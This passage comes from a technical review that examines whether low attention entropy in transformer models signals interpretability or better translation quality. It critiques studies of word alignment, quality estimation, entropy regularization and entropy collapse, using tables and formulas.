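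If only one part of a model is restricted, the model may do the same work elsewhere. Barez and colleagues give an example from research on feed-forward layers, in which an activation function called SoLU makes the strongest neurons suppress the others so that each neuron responds to fewer things. But the suppressed neurons still carried a mixture of features at low strength, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again. Gao and colleagues (2026) instead set most of a transformer's parameters to zero, which also produced much smaller circuits, but the models performed worse as sparsity increased. Barez and colleagues, who include Draye, describe interpretability as a spectrum and conclude that such methods make models easier to analyze but not completely or immediately understandable.

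In language models, the evidence that sparser attention helps comes from models whose training removed attention connections. An ordinary GPT-2 head can have very low entropy because nearly all its weight is on the start marker, and the sparse version has few such heads. Low entropy in an ordinary model therefore doesn't show that it has the simple circuits of a model trained to be sparse.

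## Whether attention entropy tracks translation quality

Low entropy might be a sign of good output, even though it doesn't show that a model has simple circuits. Premise 4 of the argument from low entropy is that lower entropy correlates with better word alignment and better translations. The reasoning is that a model that attends to the right source word is more likely to translate it correctly. A strong correlation would make entropy useful for quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference. But it wouldn't show that people can understand the model, since a model can translate well in ways that nobody can follow.

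Studies correlate attention entropy with translation quality across sentences, models or datasets. A correlation across sentences shows whether a model translates individual sentences better when its attention is more focused. A correlation across models shows whether models with more focused attention translate better on average, and a correlation across datasets shows whether one model does better on datasets where its attention is more focused. A correlation at one level can be missing or reversed at another.

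### Nouns, verbs and word alignment

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two recurrent German-to-English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. They compared the models' attention with alignments marked by hand in 508 sentences. The models differed in that each attention step in the "input-feeding" model also received information from the previous step.

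The input-feeding model translated these sentences better than the other model, scoring 27.18 BLEU against 23.85, and its attention was also closer to the human alignments. When Ghader and Monz linked each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, the alignment error rate was 37% for the input-feeding model and 60% for the other. GIZA++, a conventional alignment program, had an error rate of 31%.

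Within the input-feeding model, the link was much weaker. For each English word, Ghader and Monz measured the entropy of the attention distribution, the mismatch between attention and the human alignment, and the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability. Verbs had higher entropy than nouns and nearly twice the mismatch, but the model predicted verbs better.

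Comparing nouns with verbs isn't entirely fair, because nouns may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to attention. There are more of them, and many are rare. Comparing verbs with each other avoids this problem, and among verbs the correlation between entropy and prediction loss was low. The correlation was also low for pronouns and particles, which had more spread-out attention than nouns but relatively low prediction losses.

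The human annotators linked the average noun to 1.1 source words and the average verb to 1.2, so by their standard both should have focused attention. The model put 68% of its attention on the aligned words for nouns, but only 49% for verbs. Of the remaining attention for verbs, 16% went to adverbs and negation, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. A translator would also need these words, apart from the punctuation, to choose the right verb and its form. As with "l'homme" in the 2014 paper on attention, a spread-out distribution can be more sensible than a focused one.

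For nouns, lower attention entropy went with a closer match to the human alignment, and a closer match went with better prediction more often than for verbs. Ghader and Monz suggest that this difference explains why earlier attempts to train attention on word alignments had mixed results. Such training should help with nouns, but it could remove useful context for verbs.

### A confidence score based on attention

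In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) used attention entropy to judge whole translations, starting from an intuition about heat maps. One of their Latvian-to-English outputs turned a report of traffic accidents into a sentence about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". Its attention was scattered, with an average entropy of 2.81 nats per output word, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 17 positions. A nearly correct translation about a man with a big heart averaged 1.08 nats, equivalent to about 3 positions.

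Their confidence score has three parts. The first is the negative of the average entropy of the attention distributions for the output words. The second is the same calculation for the input words, after rescaling the weights that each input word receives from the output. The third is a coverage penalty, which lowers the score if the total weight on an input word is far from 1, as happens when the model skips a word or translates it repeatedly.

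Volunteers who were native Latvian speakers compared two recurrent systems' translations of 200 sentences in each direction. They preferred the translation with the more focused attention in 56% of pairs from English to Latvian, but in only 40% from Latvian to English. The rank correlations between the output-entropy score and their preferences were 0.123 and −0.200, respectively. With at most 200 pairs per direction, the positive result could plausibly be due to chance. The abstract describes the relationship as "only a weak correlation", although the conclusion calls it good.

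Rikters and Fishel suggest that the score penalizes good translations that aren't literal. Their example, which people rated highly despite its scattered attention, is an output about the death of a 28-year-old man who was new to San Francisco. But the output omits two facts in the reference, that the man was a chef and that someone found him dead in the stairwell of a local mall, so it arguably deserved its low score.

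The score was more successful at filtering training data. Rikters and Fishel used back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. They kept the half of these pairs with the best confidence scores and trained new systems on them along with the original data. For comparison, they also selected half with a language model that measures how natural the translations are. The table shows BLEU scores on the full test sets.

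| Direction | All synthetic pairs | Half chosen by language model | Half chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian to English | 13.81 | 14.30 | 14.83 |
| English to Latvian | 13.50 | 13.52 | 12.76 |
| English to German | 22.68 | 23.48 | 23.16 |
| German to English | 29.35 | 29.42 | 29.47 |

Filtering by attention gained 1.02 points in the best case and lost 0.74 in the worst. The 2.22-point gain in the abstract comes from a development set of 200 sentences. The filter used the whole confidence score, so the results don't show what entropy contributed. Rikters and Fishel also didn't train on a randomly chosen half. They cite earlier work in which doubling the amount of synthetic data lowered the score, so part of the gain may come from using less synthetic data.

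The filtering results conflict less with the human judgments than they first appear to. Synthetic data for a Latvian-to-English system consist of English sentences that a model has translated *into* Latvian. Low entropy agreed slightly with people's preferences in that direction, and filtering those translations helped. This could be a coincidence, since there is only one language pair to compare.

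Rikters and Fishel also used the score to combine two systems, choosing the translation with the better confidence score for each source sentence. Their results show the danger of comparing entropy across models. For English to Latvian, the two systems scored 13.74 and 13.80 BLEU, and the combination reached 14.79. For German to English, the systems scored 26.07 and 30.53, and the combination reached only 27.06, so always using the stronger system would have been much better. They point out that a poorly trained model can be more confident in a bad translation than a good model is in a decent one.

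### Entropy and human ratings across sentences

Fomicheva and colleagues ran the most thorough test across sentences, correlating human ratings of translations with several measures taken from the translation model itself. They used transformers and six language pairs. Professional translators rated 1,000 test translations for each pair on a scale from 0 to 100. The table reverses the sign for entropy, so a positive number means that lower entropy went with better ratings.

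| Language pair | Entropy, average of heads | Entropy, best head | Probability | Probability with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Nepali to English | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Estonian to English | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Romanian to English | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| English to German | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| English to Chinese | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

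"Probability" is the average log probability that the model assigned to the words of its translation. The last column averages this over 30 runs with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's neurons.

Lower average attention entropy went with better translations in all six pairs, which gives premise 4 some support. But the correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.09 for less than 1%. The model's own probabilities, which are just as easy to obtain, correlated more strongly with the ratings in every pair. So did the entropy of the output probabilities, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.61.

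The entropy of the best single head tracks quality better than the average over all heads. For Romanian it did nearly as well as the probability score, and for German it did slightly better. Its correlation is overstated if Fomicheva and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the head and to test it, but probably not by much. With 1,000 sentences, the best of 48 heads unrelated to quality would typically have a correlation of about 0.07. So the entropy of some heads does seem to contain information about quality, but averaging over all heads hides much of it.

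Sentence length may account for part of these correlations, because the entropy scores don't correct for it. If longer sentences are also harder to translate, higher entropy could predict lower ratings even if focused attention had no effect on quality.

Another reason the correlations for German are low is that the ratings varied little. The middle half lay between 81 and 93, compared with 50 to 92 for Romanian. No measure can separate translations well when nearly all of them are good, and even the probability score with dropout reached a correlation of only 0.26.

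Fomicheva and colleagues give two reasons why attention is a weak measure of translation quality. First, words in different languages don't correspond one to one, so high entropy needn't indicate a bad translation. Second, simple ways of combining heads may lose information. They add that in earlier work on recurrent models, attention entropy was competitive only when combined with other features in a model trained on human ratings.

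### Three sizes of one model

Mishra states the link between low entropy and high BLEU most directly. The main evidence is a table of results for three sizes of T5, an encoder-decoder language model, translating from English to German. METEOR, another translation score, also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

| Model | Average attention entropy | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.320 | 15.8 | 0.310 |
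| T5-Base | 0.290 | 18.2 | 0.335 |
| T5-Large | 0.273 | 19.6 | 0.346 |

The correlation between BLEU and entropy in this table is almost exactly −1, but three models are too few for that to mean much. If entropy were unrelated to quality, three models would still rank in this order by chance one time in six.

Model size is also a confounder. Larger models translate better for many reasons, and anything that changes steadily with size, such as memory use, would show the same pattern. Separating the effect of focus from that of size would require comparing models of the same size with different entropies, or an intervention such as the entropy penalty that Araabi and colleagues added to training.

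The differences in entropy are also tiny. If the entropy values are in nats, they correspond to 1.38 effective positions for the smallest model and 1.31 for the largest, so all three models would seem to attend to little more than one source token at a time. Mishra doesn't state which layers and heads were averaged, so the low values could reflect word alignment, attention sinks or both. The method section also describes a different model, the multilingual mT5.

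Evidence across sentences would help, and Mishra defines Pearson's correlation coefficient for this purpose but never reports a value. Mishra does include a scatter plot of entropy against METEOR and writes that "no strong monotonic relationship emerges", although lower entropy often came with slightly higher scores. There is no such plot for BLEU, so the claim about BLEU and entropy is based only on the three models.

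An invented example shows why the table can't replace a comparison of sentences. Two models each translate two sentences, and people rate the translations out of 100.

| Model | Entropy, sentence A | Rating, sentence A | Entropy, sentence B | Rating, sentence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 40 | 1.4 | 50 |
| Large | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | 70 |

The large model has lower entropy on average (0.7 against 1.2) and better ratings (65 against 45). But within each model, the translation with *higher* entropy is rated higher.

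Mishra qualifies the headline result by stating that low entropy doesn't ensure a good translation and that interpretability and performance are "related but not synonymous". But the paper still treats lower entropy as greater interpretability throughout, even though the correlation was supposed to support that point.

### Why alignment agreement and entropy go together

Mishra also reports that lower entropy goes with higher alignment agreement. To calculate this, Mishra ran the alignment program FastAlign and averaged the attention weights on the pairs of words it linked. If *A* is the set of pairs and *a_ts* is the weight that target word *t* gives to source word *s*, then

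$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(s,t)\in A}a_{ts}$$

Agreement and entropy are not independent measurements, because both depend on the size of the weights. Suppose a target word has one aligned source word, which receives a weight of *a*. The entropy is highest when the other *n* − 1 positions share the rest equally, so

$$H\le-a\log a-(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{n-1}$$

It is lowest when a single other position holds all the rest. For a source sentence with 20 positions, the limits are as follows.

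| Weight on the aligned word | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Highest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.97 |

High agreement forces entropy to be low. A weight of 0.9 on the aligned word limits entropy to at most 0.62 nats, about a fifth of the maximum. A head with low agreement can have almost any entropy. If it puts 0.99 of its weight on the wrong word, for example, its entropy and agreement are both close to 0.

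This makes a negative correlation likely even if attention is usually wrong. Suppose one head gives all 20 positions a weight of 0.05, so its agreement is always 0.05. Another puts 0.9 on one word and splits the rest equally among the other 19, but its top word is the aligned one only 20% of the time. Its average agreement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.8, or about 0.18. The focused head therefore has lower entropy and more than three times the agreement. Its agreement would be higher than the diffuse head's as long as its top word was the aligned one more often than chance, which here is one time in 20.

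A negative correlation shows that focused attention lands on the aligned words more often than chance. But beating chance is a low standard for an explanation, and without a coefficient, readers can't judge how far Mishra's results exceed it.

Alignment error rate, which Ghader and Monz used, avoids most of this problem when it counts only the source word with the largest weight. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 then count the same if each is the largest in its distribution. A fairer test of Mishra's claim would check whether the most-attended word is more often the aligned one when entropy is low.

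Agreement is also no higher when a model correctly divides its attention. If "l'" is linked to both "the" and "man", equal weights of 0.5 give an average of 0.5 over the two pairs. Putting all the weight on "the" gives the same average, with lower entropy. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, explains that nobody can collect correct answers for soft alignments, because people can't reliably assign exact weights to pairs of words. FastAlign also makes mistakes, as Kobayashi and colleagues' comparison showed.

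### Four English-Tamil datasets

Sriharshaa, Sivanesan and Jaya Nirmala (2026) ran two multilingual transformers, NLLB and mBART, on four sets of sentence pairs in *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil*. They calculated the entropy of cross-attention in the last decoder layer and averaged it over the words of each translation. They conclude that entropy and translation scores have a "consistent relation", with lower entropy on the datasets where scores were higher.

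The scores for mBART are below. chrF is a measure like BLEU but compares sequences of characters instead of words, which suits a language like Tamil, where words take many forms.

| Dataset | BLEU, into Tamil | chrF, into Tamil | BLEU, into English | chrF, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnTamV2 (clean) | 9.88 | 47.33 | 23.39 | 49.45 |
| NTREX (fairly clean) | 6.60 | 43.57 | 21.64 | 48.78 |
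| WikiMatrix (noisy) | 28.21 | 34.68 | 39.72 | 50.29 |
| PMIndia (very noisy) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 1.14 |

WikiMatrix doesn't fit the conclusion, because it had high entropy but also the highest BLEU score for both models in both directions. Sriharshaa and colleagues call its BLEU scores inflated, because a program collected the sentence pairs and many are badly matched. They say the high entropy explains the large difference between the BLEU and chrF scores.

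They have a point about translation into Tamil, where mBART's chrF on WikiMatrix was well below its scores on the two cleaner datasets. But mBART's chrF for translation into English was also highest on WikiMatrix. And if high entropy is the reason for distrusting a high BLEU score on a dataset, it is circular to use that dataset as evidence that entropy tracks quality.

PMIndia fits the pattern, but its scores are suspiciously low. Even a poor translation usually shares more than 1% of its character sequences with the reference, so the reference sentences probably don't match the source sentences. In that case, the scores are a poor measure of how well the models translated.

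Without these two datasets, only EnTamV2 and NTREX remain, and which one has the higher score depends on the model. When translating into English, mBART scored higher on EnTamV2, but NLLB scored higher on NTREX (25.32, compared with 18.10 on EnTamV2). Even all four datasets would be too few to show a reliable correlation, and the study doesn't report a coefficient. The datasets also differ in subject and noise, either of which could affect both entropy and BLEU.

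The study's heat maps also make it less clear what its entropy measures. On clean text, attention formed a nearly diagonal pattern, as expected of word alignment. But when mBART translated an example sentence in both directions, most of the attention was at the beginning and end of the source, where the tokens are a language code and punctuation. Sriharshaa and colleagues interpret this as reliance on the overall context. NLLB-200 has attention sinks at the same kinds of tokens, so some of the low entropy may come from sinks.

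### Misaligned attention in correct translations

Researchers had long known that attention in translation models often differs from word alignment. The 2019 survey *Neural Machine Translation* quotes Koehn and Knowles's 2017 warning that the two "may in fact dramatically diverge". This is evidence against attention as an explanation only if a good explanation should match word alignment.

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that cross-attention in transformers makes systematic alignment errors because it relies mainly on uninformative source tokens, such as the end-of-sentence marker. These tokens have value vectors close to zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the model uses them to control how much the next word depends on the source versus the translation so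 far.

Suppose a model has written "in accordance" and is about to add "with". The English words already make "with" very likely, so the model needs little from the source sentence. A head might put 0.95 of its weight on the end marker and 0.01 on the aligned source word. Entropy would be low, alignment agreement would be close to 0, and the translation would be correct. The heat map would be a bad word alignment, but it would correctly show that the head took very little from the source.

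Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". In their explanation, a bright cell in a heat map means that the words responsible for the output are probably elsewhere, in the translation so far, whereas the usual reading is that the bright cell marks the responsible word. Entropy is low in both cases, so a reader has to know about the value vectors to tell them apart.

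Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested more directly how much a translation depends on where attention is focused. In a recurrent German-to-English model, they replaced the attention weights for one output word at a time and checked whether the model still chose the same word. They counted function words, such as "the" and "of", separately from content words.

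| Replacement | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Weights shuffled, with a new top position | 33% | 6% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the original top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest shared equally | 86% | 86% |

In an example from Moradi and colleagues, the model put most of its attention on "verfügbar" and translated it as "accessible". It still produced "accessible" when they moved that weight to "alle", the German word for "everyone". They conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain the model's decisions. Since they tried only three kinds of contradictory weights, 68% and 21% are minimum figures.

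For content words, though, their results are fairly favorable to attention. When all the weight was put on the position that originally had the most, which gives an entropy of 0, 83% of these words stayed the same. With equal weights, which give the maximum entropy, 11% did. This is much stronger evidence for attention than the text classifiers provided, since equal weights often made little difference there.

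Function words depend more on the surrounding English, and the model kept over half of them when the attention weights were equal. When Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to zero, it kept only 9%, all of them commas, so even function words need some information from the source. The model kept the marker that ends the translation under at least one of the contradictory replacements in 94% of cases. The researchers therefore advise developers not to use attention to find out why a model ended a translation too early.

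The same entropy can therefore mean different things for different words. These results show whether the model repeats its original choice, which is relevant to what attention explains, but they do not measure translation quality because they do not test whether that choice was correct.

### Focused maps in a 2026 comparison

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with seven other ways of scoring how much each source token matters to each target token. They used a trained teacher model to produce maps of these scores, then gave the maps to a smaller student model that was learning to translate from scratch. If a map captures how the source relates to the translation, it should improve the student's translations.

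The teachers were Marian-MT, which translates a single language pair, and mBART, a larger multilingual model. The table shows the student's German-to-English BLEU scores when the researchers multiplied its encoder's attention scores by the maps. Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much a position's vector changes. Layer gradient × activation multiplies the vectors in the encoder's last layer by their gradients. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over randomly altered inputs.

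| Source of the map | Marian-MT teacher | mBART teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

The three most helpful explanation methods (attention, value zeroing and layer gradient × activation) also had the lowest entropy. This correlation seems to suggest that more focused explanations are more helpful, but the methods differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

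The student also had indirect information about the correct answer, because the teacher made each map using the reference translation and the student received the map during testing as well as training. The BLEU scores therefore don't measure ordinary translation quality. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank the methods. In a second version, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation instead of the human one. Attention and value zeroing again helped the most, which is better evidence that they capture something about the teacher.

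The maps rarely helped when the researchers inserted them in cross-attention, the natural place for a map from source to target. Multiplying the student's cross-attention scores by Marian-MT's attention map gave 25.6 BLEU, slightly below the score without a map, and replacing the scores with the map gave 15.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's translation diverges from the one the map was made for, so the map directs attention to the wrong source words. The large gains in the encoder may therefore depend less on word-by-word correspondence than the method's design suggests.

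The mBART results include a clear exception to the link between low entropy and better translation. mBART's attention maps had low entropy because the last source token received most of the weight for every target word. A student that added these maps to its attention scores, instead of multiplying by them, scored 25.0, about one point worse than with no map. With maps from value zeroing, which discounts a token if removing its value vector changes little, the student scored 43.4.

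As a check, the researchers tried maps with no real information about the sentence. Random maps lowered the student's score by 2.1 to 2.9 points across the three language pairs. Nearly diagonal maps, which are far more focused and look like a word-by-word alignment, lowered it by 2.9 to 4.2 points.

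## What happens when training makes attention sharper or flatter

Correlations between attention entropy and translation quality could arise because focused attention improves translation or because better models just end up with more focused attention. Experiments that change the entropy can help distinguish between these explanations. Performance was better with lower entropy in some of these experiments and with higher entropy in others.

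### Sharper attention for translation with little data

Araabi, Niculae and Monz (2024), in *Entropy– and Distance-Regularized Attention Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, noticed that English-to-German transformers trained on more text had more focused self-attention in the encoder. They tried to produce the same focus in models trained on little text by adding three penalties to the loss. For a single head, the extra terms are

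$$\alpha_{\text{peak}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H_N(a_i)\;-\;\alpha_{\text{sent}}\,H_N(\bar a)\;+\;\alpha_{\text{dist}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}a_i^{\top}D\,a_{i+1}$$

Here *a_i* is the attention distribution of word *i*, *ā* is the average of these distributions over the sentence, *H_N* is normalized entropy, *D* is a table of distances between positions, and each α sets the strength of a penalty. The peak term pushes each word to attend to few positions. The sentence term rewards a spread-out average, so that different words attend to different positions. The distance term is the expected distance between the positions that neighboring words attend to, so penalizing it favors heads in which those positions are close together.

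The table shows what the terms measure for four invented attention patterns in a four-word sentence.

| Pattern | Average entropy per word | Entropy of the average | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word attends to word 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every word attends to itself | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Words 1 to 4 attend to words 3, 1, 4 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Every word attends equally to all four | 1 | 1 | 3.75 |

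The pattern in the first row is an attention sink, which has the lowest possible entropy and distance. Only the sentence term penalizes it. Araabi and colleagues added that term because a model could otherwise minimize entropy by putting all its attention on one token.

They report the normalized entropy of the encoder's self-attention heads along with BLEU.

| Training | Sentence pairs | Lowest head | Average | Highest head | BLEU |
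|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 million | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 28.1 |
| Standard | 1 million | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 24.1 |
| Standard | 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 13.5 |
| With penalties | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 16.2 |

A gain of 2.7 points is large for a change that adds almost no computation. But the penalized model has much lower entropy than the model trained on 4 million pairs and scores 11.9 points worse, so entropy doesn't explain the difference between a good translation model and a poor one. Araabi and colleagues hypothesize that average entropy would approach zero with enough data. There is some reason to doubt this, since the most diffuse head in their table became slightly more diffuse as the data grew. More data may produce a wider mix of focused and diffuse heads. In their tests on the encoder, penalizing about six of the eight heads worked best.

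The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because it compares BLEU scores with all three penalties against scores with none. The gain could come from sharper attention, covering more of the sentence or a preference for short steps. Araabi and colleagues also tuned the penalties on the 100,000-pair dataset, while the standard model kept its settings from 2017. They cite earlier work in which using more than two heads badly hurt models trained on very little data, so a better-tuned standard model might have closed part of the gap.

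The gains Araabi and colleagues found depended on which attention they penalized. With 100,000 pairs, penalizing either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention alone raised BLEU by 1.7 points, but penalizing cross-attention raised it by only 0.6. This weakens the argument that focus helps by improving word alignment, because cross-attention links source and target words. The researchers suspect that the penalties discourage some of the reordering that translation needs.

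### Fixed attention heads

An older method, from Raganato and colleagues in 2020, replaces learned attention in the encoder with fixed patterns, such as always attending to the previous or next token. Heads with these patterns have entropy at or near zero for every sentence. Araabi and colleagues compared this method with their own on English-to-German translation, applying their penalties to self-attention in both the encoder and decoder.

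| Sentence pairs | Standard | Fixed heads | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| 250,000 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 million | 24.1 | 20.4 | 24.1 |

Fixed heads raised the score by 3.1 points with the smallest dataset and lowered it by 3.7 with the largest, although their entropy was near zero throughout. A preference for neighboring words probably helps a model that has too little data to learn where to attend, and hurts once it has enough. In Galician-to-English translation, with 10,000 pairs, fixed heads raised BLEU from 13.1 to 18.8, while the best version of the penalties reached 16.7.

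The penalties also helped less with more data. The gain fell from 3.5 points at 50,000 sentence pairs to nothing at 1 million, though penalizing cross-attention as well still gave 0.6 points at 1 million. For mBART, which was already pretrained on large amounts of text, penalties on the encoder changed BLEU by between 0 and 0.9 points across five language pairs. Penalizing the decoder as well lowered the Turkish score by 2.0 points. Fixed heads lowered the scores for all five language pairs.

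### Entropy penalties in GPT-2

*Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* (2025) tests a gentler penalty on language models such as GPT-2, one that applies only to excess entropy and has a strength learned separately for each head. Perplexity improved by up to 20%. The early layers became more focused, the most diffuse heads disappeared, and the remaining heads overlapped less in function. Greater variety among heads could explain the improvement just as well as lower entropy.

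Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, describe a similar penalty in more detail. They wanted a version of GPT-2 that runs faster on encrypted data, so they removed its layer normalization and the nonlinear functions in its feed-forward layers. Training then failed. Many heads in the early layers had close to the maximum entropy, while many in the deeper layers had almost none. After stabilizing the model by rescaling the feed-forward outputs, they added this penalty for each head:

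$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}(H-\theta\log T)^2&\text{if }|H-\theta\log T|>0.2\log T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*H* is the head's average entropy, *T* is the length of the text, and θ is a target that the model learns separately for each head. For a text of 128 tokens and a θ of 0.5, any entropy between about 1.5 and 3.4 nats incurs no penalty. The penalty applies above and below this range, so it also discourages a head from being far more focused than its target.

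Perplexity on computer code fell from 3.48 to 3.21, compared with 2.69 for ordinary GPT-2. This reversed about a third of the increase caused by the simplification. Jha and Reagen added the penalty and learnable softmax temperatures at the same time, and both change entropy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

When other experiments changed attention, better performance did not always come with lower entropy. Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Crisp Attention*, set 80% of DistilBERT's attention weights to zero during fine-tuning and got higher accuracy on one sentiment task. The modified attention mechanism in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) improved performance while entropy stayed about the same.

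### Flatter attention and biased classifiers

A classifier that focuses on very few words may be relying on the wrong ones. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues studied hate-speech detectors that flag harmless sentences, such as "As a Muslim woman, I agree", for mentioning particular groups. They fine-tuned BERT with a loss term that rewards high attention entropy in every layer, to make the model use more of the context.

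The bias test uses artificial sentences in which each group appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. The AUC in the table is the chance that the model scores a hateful sentence above a harmless one about the same group. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The F1 scores are for real posts.

| Dataset | AUC, BERT | AUC, higher entropy | F1, BERT | F1, higher entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
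| Misogyny, English | 71.0% | 80.1% | 69.6% | 70.9% |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3% | 48.6% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Hate speech, several targets | 69.4% | 74.3% | 64.7% | 83.1% |

The English result is a clear improvement. In Italian, both models did slightly worse than guessing on the artificial sentences. The large rise in F1 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of those test posts are hateful, so a classifier that labeled every post hateful would also score about 83%.

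Attanasio and colleagues also used low entropy as a warning sign. In models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, they listed the words whose own attention had the lowest average entropy. Many of these words appeared almost exclusively in hateful training examples. For "shut", the figure was 96%. They take this as evidence that the models had memorized the words instead of reading them in context, but they didn't remove the words to check how much the models' decisions depended on them.

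Their result contradicts the translation experiment less directly than it seems to. Araabi and colleagues lowered the entropy of individual heads, whereas Attanasio and colleagues averaged the heads' weights before computing entropy. Sharply focused heads can have a high-entropy average if they attend to different words, so the same attention pattern could satisfy both the peak penalty and the fairness term.

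Zayed and colleagues found evidence against the idea that flatter attention is generally fairer. They multiplied the attention scores of trained classifiers by a constant β, which flattens attention if it is below 1 and sharpens it if it is above 1. They chose the value that gave the best fairness on validation data while reducing AUC by less than 3%. For BERT, the best β was between 0.3 and 0.5 on all three datasets. For RoBERTa, a similar model, it was 0.5 on one dataset but 4 and 9 on the others. Their explanation is that a wider context helps if the model was focusing on stereotyped words, but can introduce such words if it wasn't.

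Zayed and colleagues measured fairness by how little the rate of positive labels changes when someone swaps the gender words in a text. The chosen β improved it by 0.6% to 2.7%, while Attanasio and colleagues' training method changed it by −3.3% to +0.3%. This isn't a failed replication, because the two teams measured different things. But Zayed and colleagues tested entropy more cleanly, because they changed only β and kept the model's parameters the same.

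### Entropy collapse

Attention entropy can also become very low when training fails completely. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* that attention entropy often fell sharply, sometimes to nearly zero, when a transformer's loss oscillated or diverged. They call this entropy collapse. In one experiment, they suddenly multiplied a vision transformer's attention scores by 10. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, caused entropy collapse and made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than one left alone.

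They also proved that the minimum possible entropy shrinks exponentially as the query and key matrices grow. For 100 positions, the minimum is 2.48 nats at σ = 5 and 0.05 nats at σ = 10, where σ combines the size of these matrices with the size of the inputs. Their remedy, σReparam, makes the overall size of each weight matrix a separate learned number, so that the size changes more smoothly. Seven of eight training setups for a vision transformer diverged without σReparam, and none did with it.

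Preventing collapse made training more reliable but did not improve translation. An ordinary English-to-German model with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers failed to train in all three runs. With σReparam, all three runs succeeded and averaged 28.5 BLEU. But a model of the same depth trained with DeepNorm, a method that rescales the residual connections, scored 29.2, and adding σReparam lowered this to 28.3.

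Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability. Multiplying the scores by 10 lowers entropy, but it also makes the weights react more strongly to changes in the queries and keys. *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) proposes that concentrated weights enlarge the gradients until training breaks down. When Hong and Lee trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary softmax, entropy fell, gradients grew and the loss diverged. Entropy stayed higher and training was stable when they normalized the queries and keys, or when they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that amplifies differences less. Both changes affect more than entropy, so it is still partly unclear whether entropy collapse causes the instability.

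A model can train normally even when its attention entropy is near zero. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of entropy collapse. In "benign" collapse, nearly every token attends to itself, while in "malignant" collapse, the rows of the attention table become nearly redundant. Models usually crash in the malignant case but train normally in the benign one. The first two rows of the four-word table above are extreme examples of each, and both have zero entropy. The distinction doesn't fully predict whether training will succeed, since many heads in successfully trained Llama models put most of their weight on the first token for every query, which makes their rows similar too.

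Attention can be focused even before a model has learned anything, so a sharp heat map may not reflect learned patterns. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), if the random starting values of the query and key matrices vary too much, attention concentrates on a few tokens by chance, and learning useful patterns would take prohibitively long.

### Which experiments tested interpretability

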